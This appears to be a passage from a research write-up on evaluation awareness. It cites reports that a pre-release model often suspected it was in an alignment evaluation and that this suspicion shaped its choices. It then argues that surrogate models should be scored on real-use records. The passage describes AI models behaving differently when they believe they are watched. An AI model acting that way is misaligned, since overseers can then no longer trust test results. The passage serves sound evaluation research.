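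Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so a surrogate fitted to their test answers may describe only how they behave in tests. In one evaluation covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suspicion doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that reviewers in Anthropic's own audits of the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. cheema criticises the company for saying little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

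Holding back some of the test questions doesn't solve this problem, because the language model may be just as likely to treat those as a test. A surrogate could then score highly on the held-out questions and still mispredict how the model behaves in ordinary use. Researchers would need to score the surrogate separately on records of real conversations and tasks that contained no particular sign of a test.
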